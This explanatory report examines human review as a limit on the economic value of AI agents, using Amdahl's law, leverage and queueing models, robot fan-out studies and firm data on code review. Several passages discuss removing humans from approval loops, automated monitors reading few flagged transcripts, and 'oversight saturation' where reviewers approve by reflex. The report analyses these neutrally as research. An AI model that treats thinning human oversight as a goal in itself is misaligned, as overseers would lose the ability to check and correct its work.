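# Human review as a limit on the economic value of AI agents

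## What does it mean for human review to limit an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages, rather than only giving answers. Companies use agents to write software, do research and handle office work, but often a person still has to accept the work before anyone relies on it. Agents work quickly and careful reading is slow, so review can take most of the time. Some people conclude that agents will replace human labor only once people stop reviewing their work.

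Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent for ten small changes to a program. Ten copies of the agent work in parallel and finish in twenty minutes, before the programmer has started reading. Reading each change properly takes half an hour, so the programmer accepts the last one five hours and twenty minutes after the start. If the agents took one minute instead of twenty, the whole job would still take five hours and one minute.

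Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex*, report that most people on their team at OpenAI could comfortably manage three to five agent sessions at a time. Beyond that, engineers forgot which session was doing what, and productivity dropped. Boonstra (2026), at Google, describes in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* how writing code became very fast, and reviewing and integrating it became the slow part.

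The programmer's decision to accept or reject a change is an approval step, a point where work stops until a person decides. Software teams usually put this step at the pull request, a proposed code change that its author submits for review before anyone merges it. Review throughput is how many pieces of work a person or team can check in a given time, here two changes an hour. Latency is the time one piece takes from start to acceptance, including waiting. Adding reviewers raises throughput but does much less to reduce latency. A second programmer would double the number of changes read in an hour, but the first change would still take fifty minutes because reading it would still take half an hour.

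A person is in the loop if the agent cannot proceed without their approval, and on the loop if they watch and can intervene while the agent carries on. Human attention is a hard cap on the agent's work only in the first case. Some writers use these terms differently. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI project in which agents wrote every line of a product and engineers could skip reading the pull requests, but says that humans "always remain in the loop". By the definitions here, those engineers were in the loop when they chose what to build and on the loop for the code.

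### What a person approves

"Human approval" covers several quite different arrangements, and they use up very different amounts of attention.

- Each action. The agent asks before it runs a command, sends a message or spends money. A job of two hundred steps can bring two hundred questions.
- A plan. In the system that Kotliarskyi and colleagues built, an agent can study the code and write an implementation plan. Once the engineers are satisfied with it, the agent splits the plan into a tree of tasks for agents to work through, so a single decision sets off many pieces of work.
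- A finished product, such as a pull request, a report or a contract. The reviewer need not see all of it. In the same system, a designer who requests a feature gets back a packet that includes a video of the feature running in the real product.
- A sample. A person reads some of the work and lets the rest through.
- Results after the fact. Engineers on Lopopolo's project validated outcomes and turned users' complaints into new requirements, while agents often merged their own changes.

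People can end up reviewing only a very small sample of what agents do. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and people read about 50 of them. These monitors look for harmful behavior, and the 50 come from flags that software has already filtered, so we can infer little from these figures about how much of the agents' work people check for quality.

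One project can also mix several of these arrangements. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of the JavaScript runtime Bun, used Anthropic's Claude to translate the whole program into another programming language, Rust, in eleven days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that about 64 copies of Claude worked at once and wrote around 1,300 lines a minute at the peak. The final change added just over a million lines, which would take 280 hours to read at one line a second without a break.

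Sumner read a lot of the code but relied mainly on other checks: a test suite with more than a million assertions, and at least two further copies of Claude per change with orders to find faults in it. When every test passed, Sumner tried some commands by hand and pressed the merge button. So there was one approval step for a million lines, and for the thousands of smaller changes underneath it Sumner was on the loop. The team later found and fixed 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before the rewrite and then broke. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, and so is not a neutral witness to how well this went.)

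In this case, verification and authorization are also separate, though an approval step usually combines them. Verification means finding out whether the work is correct and is what the user wanted, which a person or a machine can do. Authorization means giving permission to go ahead. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish the two when tracking how far AI companies have handed their research over to agents. According to them, people have already handed over most of the reviewing, but senior staff still make consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to deploy a model.

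### The argument

The case for removing people runs in four steps.

1. Agents produce work faster than people can check it. This is an empirical claim, and it may be true of some work and false of other work.
2. A person must approve every piece of work before it takes effect. This is a choice of policy, although sometimes a law or a contract makes the choice.
3. So human attention caps the output of agents. This follows from 1 and 2, given some assumptions about how people review.
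4. So replacing human labor requires taking people out of the loop. This does not follow from 3 alone. It needs a further empirical claim about how much labor the checking takes, and a decision about what counts as replacing labor.

People with very different goals accept most of this. TechBriefly's *OpenAI Codex head says human typing speed is a bottleneck for AGI* (2025) quotes Alexander Embiricos, who leads product development for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. He wants to relieve people of reviewing the agent's code, but said that unless the agent also validates its own work, "you're still bottlenecked on, like, can you go review all that code?"

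Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organization, expect the same thing to happen in AI research and want governments to watch it closely. They argue that the steps people still handle slow down everything else, and that companies under competitive pressure hand those steps to AI one by one. They cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. This is limited evidence that review holds agents back, because some of the waiting is presumably for new instructions rather than approval, and an idle session may cost very little.

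### Tool AI and the replies to it

The dispute predates today's agents and began as one about safety. Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell when he published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of a nonprofit that worked on the risks of very capable AI. He criticized the institute for assuming that advanced AI would act on its own, and proposed "tool AI" as a better default assumption.

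Karnofsky described tool AI and agent AI as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given the data they have. A tool then gives a person a readable summary of the calculation, while an agent executes the action. Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Nearly all software at the time kept calculation and execution separate, so Karnofsky thought programmers could simply leave out the execution step. In this report's terms, tool AI puts a person in the loop for every action.

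Two passages in the essay bear on the later economic argument. Karnofsky allowed that people could drop particular steps of human review, such as reviewing an AI's proposals to collect more data, once it was clear that those steps worked as intended. Karnofsky also anticipated the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals, and replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. In this reply, Karnofsky addressed what people ought to do and did not deny that the competitive pressure exists.

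In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that agents will beat tools on both economic value and intelligence. The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest step comes to dominate a process as the other steps speed up. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of the whole process. As the AI improves, the gain from removing the overseer grows, until removal may be worthwhile even if the AI is worse than the person in other respects. Gwern adds that the person may stop contributing at all. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

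Trading is an extreme example, though, because its problem is latency. An order that arrives late may be worthless, and hiring more overseers would not make any single decision faster. The programmer with ten changes has mostly a throughput problem, so a second reader helps a good deal. Gwern also concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents. He therefore predicts constant pressure to remove people, but not how often they will be removed.

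Gwern points out that a system able to act can choose which data to gather and how long to think about a question, so it can learn more from the same resources. A very short proof also shows that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can always decline to act. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting does not help. It leaves out the harm from wrong actions while the agent is learning, which is the usual reason for having an approval step.

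Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, gave a different answer in a May 2023 comment on *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), an essay Barak wrote for Windows on Theory. Barak sees tools and agents as specialized parts rather than competitors. In Barak's view, training a model to predict static data is very hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence, so most of the computation goes into a predictor that does not act. Developers then add a thin layer that makes it into a chatbot or an agent. For models like GPT-3.5, Barak put the predictor's share of the computation at 99.9%.

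Barak's answer is sometimes useful against Gwern's claim about intelligence, but it does not rebut the economic claim. In the same discussion, Barak denied arguing that humans must always be in the loop, and he did not claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. His answer does help separate how capable a model is from which of its actions need a person's approval. If the same predictor can be used in either an adviser or an agent, its capability does not determine what needs approval, and whoever deploys it still has to decide.

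### What each step would need

To show that agents work faster than people can check, someone has to measure both speeds on the same work and to the same standard. Lopopolo reports about a million lines of code, 1,500 pull requests and 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, which comes to roughly 2,300 lines a day for each engineer. We won't know whether a person can check that much properly until somebody times it. Nobody could have kept up with Bun's 1,300 lines a minute. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday in November 2026. Even if its staff did nothing but check, they would have to get through each eight-hour day of agent work in less than about 85 minutes to cover everything. That may be feasible for some tasks but not others.

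The claim that every piece of an agent's work needs approval requires either a binding rule or evidence that approval prevents more loss than it causes. It isn't true of agents in general, because Lopopolo's team made human review optional and kept shipping. But that product was internal, with hundreds of users, and mistakes were easy to correct. Lopopolo writes that having so few barriers to merging would be irresponsible where agents produce less, and warns against assuming that the results carry over to teams without similar tooling. Osmani (2026) also argues in *Agentic Code Review* that circumstances matter, because a solo developer with no users has a different problem from a team that maintains a ten-year-old application.

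Reviewers' limited attention caps output only if the number of reviewers and the size of each piece stay fixed, and if reviewers really read what they approve. A team can hire more reviewers, or have them approve one plan instead of forty changes. Reviewers can also start approving work without checking it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents outpace their overseers, as people come to trust the output too much and repeated requests wear them down until they approve by reflex. Attention then still limits how much people check, but no longer how much they approve.

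The last step depends on what "replacing labor" means. Labor substitution is producing the same output with fewer hours of human work, and it is full when no hours remain. Full substitution removes people from the loop by definition, but partial substitution can save many hours while they stay in it. Suppose each of the programmer's ten changes would have taken three hours to write by hand. Thirty hours of writing have become five hours of reading, and a person still approves every change. The leverage, meaning the hours of work done by hand that one hour of human attention replaces, is six if we ignore the time spent giving instructions. Sumner's estimate for Bun implies far higher leverage, with one engineer doing in eleven days what would have taken three engineers about a year. People must leave the loop for large partial savings only if leverage stays low as long as they remain in it.

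## How does an approval step cap what agents can produce?

In the example of the programmer with ten changes, the agents took 20 minutes and the programmer spent five hours reading their work. The agents accounted for one sixteenth of the total time, so infinitely fast agents would have raised the pace by only about 7%. Amdahl's law generalizes this calculation.

### Amdahl's law

The law is named after Amdahl, an IBM computer designer who doubted that computers would gain much from running many processors side by side. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), he observed that about 40% of the instructions computers carried out were "housekeeping", or data management, which had to run in sequence. If 40% of a job cannot speed up, the whole job can run at most 2.5 times as fast. Amdahl thought a machine dedicated to one purpose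 might halve the housekeeping, and put the upper limit at five to seven times the sequential rate.

Suppose the part that a machine can speed up takes a share f of the original time, and that it becomes s times as fast. The remaining share, 1 − f, takes as long as before, so:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a step takes a fraction f of the total time, speeding up that step alone always speeds up the whole job by a factor of less than 1/(1 − f). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which is about AI agents in chip design, gives an example in which writing the design takes 20% of the time. Making that step 20 times as fast speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1.235, and doing it instantly would raise the factor only to 1.25.

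In Gwern's trading example, the overseer accounts for half the delay, so f is 0.5 and the ceiling is two. Gwern also writes that eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by no more than 10%. The correct figure is 11%, because the same work then takes 0.9 of the time and 1/0.9 is 1.11. Equating the rise in output with the share of time saved makes little difference here, but in the trading example it would give a rise of 50% instead of 100%.

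The formula also quantifies how the pressure to remove the overseer grows as the algorithm gets faster. Suppose the algorithm and the overseer each take one second per decision. Removing the overseer would double the pace. If the algorithm becomes ten times as fast, a decision takes 1.1 seconds with the overseer and 0.1 seconds without, so removing the overseer makes the process 11 times as fast.

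Amdahl's ceiling assumes that more of one step can never make up for less of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relaxes this assumption for research in which machines can do some tasks and only people can do the rest. Even with unlimited computing power, output cannot exceed L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), where L is the amount of human labor, α is the share of tasks that machines can do, and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task substitutes for another. If machines can do 90% of the tasks and σ is zero, the ceiling is ten times what the people could produce alone, which is Amdahl's limit. With the same share of tasks and σ at 0.5, it is a hundred times. A strict approval rule sets σ to zero for at least that step, because extra drafting cannot make up for a missing approval.

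Real processes may not even reach the limit set by Amdahl's law. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports a test of the law on teams of language models, with no person involved. Adding models helped most on tasks with independent parts and did almost nothing for tasks where each step depended on the one before. Even on the most parallel tasks, the speed-up stayed well below the limit.

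### What an hour of attention replaces

Amdahl's law is about elapsed time, whereas labor substitution depends on leverage.

Suppose a piece of work takes H hours by hand. With an agent, a person spends S hours specifying the task and R hours on each review, and accepts a share a of what the agent submits. The agent redoes whatever the person rejects, and the person reviews it again. If every version has the same chance of acceptance, an accepted piece needs 1/a reviews on average, so:

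leverage = H / (S + R/a)

Suppose a job would take a person eight hours by hand. With an agent, the person spends half an hour specifying the job and an hour reviewing each submission, and accepts 80% of submissions. That comes to 0.5 + 1/0.8 = 1.75 hours per accepted piece, so the leverage is 8/1.75, or about 4.6. An agent that finishes in a second has the same leverage as one that takes all night, because the formula does not include the agent's speed.

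Making the agent more accurate raises the leverage much less than having the person read fewer pieces. Even an agent that never made a mistake would raise it only to 5.3, because the person would still spend an hour reading each piece.

| Arrangement | Human hours per piece | Leverage | Defective share of delivered work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review every piece | 1.75 | 4.6 | 0% |
| Review every piece, agent never wrong | 1.5 | 5.3 | 0% |
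| Review one piece in five | 0.75 | 10.7 | 16% |
| Review nothing | 0.5 | 16 | 20% |

If the person reviews only one output in five, that fifth is sound, but the other four fifths still have the agent's usual 20% defect rate. The overall rate is therefore 16%, so four fifths of the defects remain. These figures also assume that reviewers catch every defect and reject nothing sound. With real reviewers, some defects would remain even in the first row.

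Leverage counts a defective piece as output. If we count it as worthless instead, skipping review still yields 12.8 hours' worth of sound work per hour of attention, compared with 4.6 under full review. Reviewing everything is therefore justified only if defects are worse than worthless, because they do harm or are expensive to find and repair later, which varies by task.

The formula leaves out some human time, such as the time spent explaining a rejection or getting back into a task after an interruption. Including it would increase the denominator and lower the leverage.

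### Specification as a second limit

Without review, the leverage in the example is H/S, or 16, and people still limit it through the time they spend specifying the task. Removing review helps less when a task takes longer to specify. In the example, where specification takes half an hour, dropping review makes leverage 3.5 times as high. If specification took two hours, dropping review would raise leverage only from about 2.5 to 4.

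*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives a fuller accounting, which divides human effort into specifying a task, checking the output, correcting errors and breaking the task into pieces that agents can handle. It models a task as a series of decisions and calls a decision "novel" if the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. Somebody has to settle the novel decisions even if a machine can check the output perfectly, because knowing that an answer is wrong isn't enough to work out which answer the person wanted.

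In one of Liang's simulations, two agents of different ability face tasks in which 30% of the decisions are novel. Specifying one novel decision takes one unit of human effort, so specification takes an average of 0.30 units per decision with either agent. The total human effort per decision is 0.84 units with the weaker agent and 0.36 with the stronger one, so specification's share of that effort rises from about 36% to about 83%. This is a worked example, for which Liang chose the error rates and effort values rather than measuring them.

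Liang concludes that better agents reduce the effort per decision, but that a task twice as large still takes twice the effort. Liang acknowledges that this follows almost directly from the assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that each decision needs its own instruction, because one instruction can settle many decisions, as an approved plan does in OpenAI's system for managing Codex agents.

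Suppose half an hour of specification covers ten pieces of work in the earlier example, so S falls to 0.05 hours per piece. Leverage without review rises to 160, but with full review it rises only from 4.6 to 6.2. Reducing specification time therefore has its full effect only if review time also falls, and vice versa.

People also rarely specify everything at the start. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents working for the same person. One has stopped building a daily sales report until the person says which time zone defines a business day. The other has stopped building a checkout until the person says whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

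In a model by Wang and colleagues, an agent can ask a question, search old records for the answer, or get on with work that does not depend on it. Answering one agent delays every other agent that is waiting, so whether a question is worth asking depends on what the other agents need. The researchers tested this with groups of four purchasing agents and a scripted manager. When the manager was available only a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, a policy that accounted for these delays cost 11.2% less on average than one that considered each agent separately. The test covered only ten groups of tasks and the results varied widely among them, although the model had predicted a similar saving of 9.4%. When the manager was always available and searching was expensive, the two policies cost the same.

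### Waiting for a reviewer

The calculations so far include only the time a person spends working on a piece. Finished work and open questions also have to wait until a person is available, and that wait can be much longer than the review.

Suppose a reviewer can check ten pieces a day. Work arrives at random, and review times vary, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). Queueing theory then gives the average time from a piece's arrival to the end of its review:

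time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

When eight pieces arrive a day, each takes half a day on average to get through review. At nine a day, the average is a whole day, and at 9.5 it is two days. The review itself takes a tenth of a day, and the rest is waiting. Going from eight pieces a day to 9.5 adds 19% to the work but quadruples the average time.

Because work arrives in bunches, pieces wait even when the reviewer has spare time overall. At eight arrivals a day, the reviewer is idle for a fifth of the time, but can't use a quiet Monday to review what arrives on Tuesday. The busier the reviewer is, the fewer gaps remain for clearing a backlog. At ten arrivals a day, the most the reviewer can handle, the queue has no stable average length and tends to keep growing. At twelve, it grows by about two pieces a day, and faster agents would only lengthen it.

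*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula that allows for any pattern of review times. The average wait before a review starts is the average review time multiplied by one factor for how busy the reviewers are and another for how much review times vary. At nine arrivals a day, with the review times assumed above, the wait is 0.9 days. It would be half as long if every review took the same time.

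Agents can therefore reduce the average human time per task and still lengthen the average wait. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the "variance wedge". It arises when some errors get past review and require long repairs later. Suppose tasks arrive every two hours on average and take exactly an hour by hand, so the average wait is half an hour. If agents write the first drafts, each review takes 18 minutes, but one task in twenty also needs ten hours of repairs. Average human time per task falls from 60 minutes to 48, yet by their formula the average wait rises to about two and a quarter hours.

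If the manual process is close to overload, though, a modest saving in average time can shorten the queue even if the work becomes less predictable. Bartolucci and Vivo's model implies that average task time is a poor guide to whether agents will make queues worse, but not that they usually will.

Adding reviewers shortens waits considerably when there is a queue. The programmer's example understated this because its first change had no queue ahead of it. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, applies the standard formula for several operators who share one queue. By that formula, with nine arrivals a day, adding a second, equally fast reviewer cuts the average latency from a full day to about an eighth of a day. The average can't fall below a tenth of a day, because the review itself takes that long.

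Under the same framework, a company has to consider how many reviewers are on duty when it decides which actions need a person's approval, and the reverse. If a rule sends reviewers more cases than they can handle, the backlog keeps growing, even if the rule seems sensible.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robot researchers were asking this question long before coding agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once:

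fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction effort is roughly how long a person must spend on it before leaving it alone again. If an agent needs five minutes of instruction and then works for 20 minutes, one person can keep five agents going, which is a fan-out of five. The programmer's agents worked for 20 minutes but needed 30 minutes of review, which gives a fan-out of 50/30, or about 1.7, so two agents would have been enough to keep the programmer busy all day.

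If those agents took one minute instead of 20, fan-out would fall to 1.03, and a single agent would keep the programmer fully occupied. That isn't a bad result, because leverage can be high even when fan-out is low. Fan-out is the number of agents a person can keep busy, while leverage measures how much manual work the person avoids.

Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots in *Fan-out* (2004). They used a slightly different formula, dividing the time a robot stays active after a command by the time the person spends on it. Eight people, each with 18 robots available, raced to find ten targets in mazes. On average, they kept 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at the first obstacle, 2.9 when the robots could bounce around obstacles, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a path through their surroundings.

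Olsen and Wood also varied the robots' speed. At speeds of 3, 6 and 9, people kept 2.54, 1.21 and 0.89 of the simplest robots active. Multiplying speed by the number of active robots gives a rough measure of total movement, which hardly changed at 7.6, 7.3 and 8.0. A faster robot reached the next obstacle sooner and then waited for a person. This matches the leverage formula, where the agent's speed drops out.

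Making robots five times as fast did raise total movement, by about 80%, when the robots could bounce around obstacles. Olsen and Wood suggest that people with fewer active robots spent less time monitoring them and switching between them. So the time a person needs per robot tends to rise with the number of robots. The OpenAI engineers who lost track of their sessions had the same problem.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) found that both of the older, commonly used formulas overestimate fan-out because they don't distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets only an upper bound on fan-out, and people fall further below it as their estimate becomes less accurate. Likewise, a person who checks on a reliable coding agent every two minutes gets little benefit from its reliability.

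Greater autonomy can also require more of the operator's attention. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that works alone for long periods but accepts only instructions written in formal logic. Writing them takes so long that the operator ends up worse off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, is working on its own for longer. Longer runs raise fan-out only if the time people spend specifying and reviewing grows more slowly than the time the agent works. For example, if an agent works for twice as long and produces twice as much to read, fan-out doesn't change.

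Most people were far below these limits in mid-2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) covers users of OpenAI's Codex in one week of June. About 67% of users with organizational accounts never had two agents working at the same time. Among OpenAI staff, only 11% never did, and nearly 29% had five or more running at once at some point. The heaviest 1% of staff ran about 71 or more hours of agent work a day, equivalent to at least about three agents working around the clock. These figures show how many agents people run, but not how carefully they check the results, so they don't measure fan-out.

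### Which delays can parallel agents hide?

In the eight-hour job, the person spends 1.75 hours on each accepted piece. Suppose the agent needs four hours per attempt, or five hours per accepted piece including redone work. A single piece then takes 6.75 hours from start to acceptance, and the person is idle for five of them. With more agents, the person can spend those hours specifying and reviewing other pieces.

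| Agent's hours per attempt | Accepted pieces per eight-hour day, one agent | Agents needed to keep the person busy | Accepted pieces per day with that many agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Almost 0 | 4.6 | 1 | 4.6 |

About four slow agents produce as much as one instantaneous agent, if somebody schedules the work so that nothing has to wait. A fifth slow agent would add nothing, because one person can specify and review at most 4.6 pieces a day, and running more agents in parallel doesn't give that person more hours.

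For the same reason, a two-day wait for a reviewer may do little harm if the agent has other work, although more unfinished work piles up. If 9.5 changes arrive each day and each waits two days, the queue holds 19 on average.

Running agents in parallel doesn't reduce the delay when each task depends on the last one. If each of ten such jobs could start only after a person had accepted the one before, they would take 67.5 hours with one slow agent or with a hundred. Parallel agents also don't help when a decision loses its value quickly, as in Gwern's trading example. *SARC* treats the time within which people can still easily undo an action as a deadline. If the average wait for approval is longer than that, the approval process is too slow as designed.

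Throughput is harder to get around. *Between Spark and Silicon* gives a simple condition for it, which is that the daily checking time per reviewer must stay below the hours each reviewer has in a day. That checking time is the number of pieces produced per day, multiplied by the share sent for checking and the time each check takes, then divided by the number of reviewers. A company can therefore reduce it by producing less, checking a smaller share, checking faster or hiring more reviewers, but making the agents faster can only increase it.

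If reviewing capacity stays fixed while agents produce more every year, the share that people check has to keep falling. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, includes a proof that this share must fall towards zero to keep the backlog bounded. For example, if reviewers can just keep up today and submissions double every year, in three years they could review only one piece in eight.

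## What happened when coding agents met human code review?

Code review is a good place to look for the limit in practice because programmers were reviewing each other's work long before agents arrived, and their tools record when each step happens. A programmer or an agent changes a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request. Automated tests run, and another programmer reads the changed lines. The reviewer can approve the change, comment on it or ask for revisions, which the author makes before the reviewer looks again. After approval, somebody merges the change into the main code, and users get it in a later release. A pull request therefore waits for a reviewer to open it, then goes back and forth until the reviewer is satisfied. Much of that second period is also spent waiting for the author to revise or the reviewer to return.

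### How much of the extra code became finished software?

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking what engineering teams do. The records include code changes, calendar entries, AI tool use, and tasks in Jira, a system teams use to list their work. The paper's November 14, 2026 version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

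Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton use staggered difference-in-differences, which compares how a firm changed after adopting agents with how other firms changed over the same months. This removes anything that affected all firms alike, such as a slow December, but it measures the effect of agents only if the adopters would otherwise have changed in the same way as the other firms. They find this plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

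In the November version, firms that adopted agents wrote 44% more lines of code and opened 35.7% more pull requests, but resolved only 13.7% more Jira issues. An issue is a single task and counts as resolved once the work is running in the live product, so resolved issues are closer to finished output than code is. Chen and Stratton call the 13.7% increase statistically borderline.

The version in circulation in October, dated August 4, had less encouraging figures.

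| | August version | November version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change, more than +12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline |

The new estimate for resolved issues is outside the range Chen and Stratton considered possible three months earlier. Agents may have become more useful during the five added months, or the different set of firms may have changed the result. Either way, finished work increased much less than the amount of code did, but the exact figure is unreliable.

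Counting issues would understate output if firms with agents took on bigger ones. In the August version, Chen and Stratton checked this with a model that predicts how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. A harder problem is that firms that pay to have their engineering measured may be better run than most, as Woodruff notes. Adoption is also defined for whole firms, so the figures average over engineers who use agents all day and others who never do.

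Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied individuals instead of firms and found an even wider gap. They had records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, and used a matched event study, which compares people who start using a tool with similar people who don't. Commits, the small saved changes that make up a pull request, rose by 40% with autocomplete. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But the number of projects rose by only about 50% and releases by about 30%, according to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

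Much of that gap seems to open before reviewers see any code. For conversational assistants, Quartz (2026) reports increases of 741% in lines written, 65% in code submitted for review and 20% in releases. Lines of code are a poor measure of work, since AI tools can be wordy and developers throw a lot away. Still, reviewers could be responsible for at most the drop from 65% to 20%, and testers and whoever decides when to release may account for part of that.

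Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so extra AI effort makes up for very little missing human effort. This elasticity is σ in the ceiling formula from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If the estimate carries over to that formula, and machines can do 90% of the tasks, output could reach about 22 times what people produce alone, compared with ten times under Amdahl's law.

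However, DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI*, a vendor newsletter, points out that the economists infer the elasticity from how the gains shrink along the chain. The elasticity therefore describes the gap in economists' terms and isn't separate evidence that people cause it. DX also asks whether the gap is a lasting feature of software work or whether companies just haven't reorganized yet, and a single elasticity can't settle that either.

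### Longer queues at most firms

Chen and Stratton provide the evidence that review itself slowed down. In the November version, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer to start rose by 59.9%, and the review took 58.5% longer once it had started. (The total rose by less than either part, presumably because these are separate estimates.) Reviewers also wrote 38.6% more comments per change.

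This happened even though 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI tools for code review. People still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments. In 82.8% of cases the reviewer already knew the code, which makes review capacity hard to increase by spending more. Woodruff concludes that this capacity depends on how many people understand each part of a system. The earlier queueing examples assumed that a second reviewer is as fast as the first, but a new hire would be slower for some time.

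The day before he read the November version, Woodruff had argued that most teams approve code with little scrutiny when they have too much of it to review. He withdrew that claim because reviewers at these firms seemed to be reading more carefully. However, at one company with unusually good records, review did become somewhat more cursory.

### One company's order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

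The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and his colleagues checked whether people were gaming the measure by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

It is less clear how much of the doubling AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, relative to coworkers whose use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% at first and by about half at the level of use reached in April 2026. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, when almost everyone used AI, so there was almost no one to compare with. They therefore estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates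 of the average effect of adoption, one of which was not statistically significant. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, and light users gained nothing.

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because the company had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

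The table below converts the percentages into numbers of pull requests, with the early 2025 total set at 100, because the percentages fell while the total grew. The results are approximate because He and colleagues give rounded shares.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed, with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Reviewed, without a comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
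| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

People wrote comments on only 26 of the 210 additional pull requests. The number of reviews with written comments grew about as fast as the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. It looks as if each person had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and the remaining pull requests were approved without comment or got no human review.

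Silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled while commented reviews stayed flat, as one would expect if reviewers were short of time. But a silent approval can also follow a careful reading, since a good change may need no comment. He et al. counted comments and could not see how long anyone spent reading.

The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the period, the company began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval, and no human approval step.

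Changes that people read carefully took longer to merge. He and colleagues tracked the 90th percentile of the time from first commit to merge, which the slowest tenth of changes exceeded. For changes that a person reviewed with comments, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of about 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. For all changes together, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because more and more of them skipped careful review.

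After controlling for each change's size, author and month, He et al. found that AI-written changes waited about 15% longer than others for their first human review, then took about 20% longer to go from that review to the merge. The time spent coding before the pull request opened was slightly shorter for AI-written changes.

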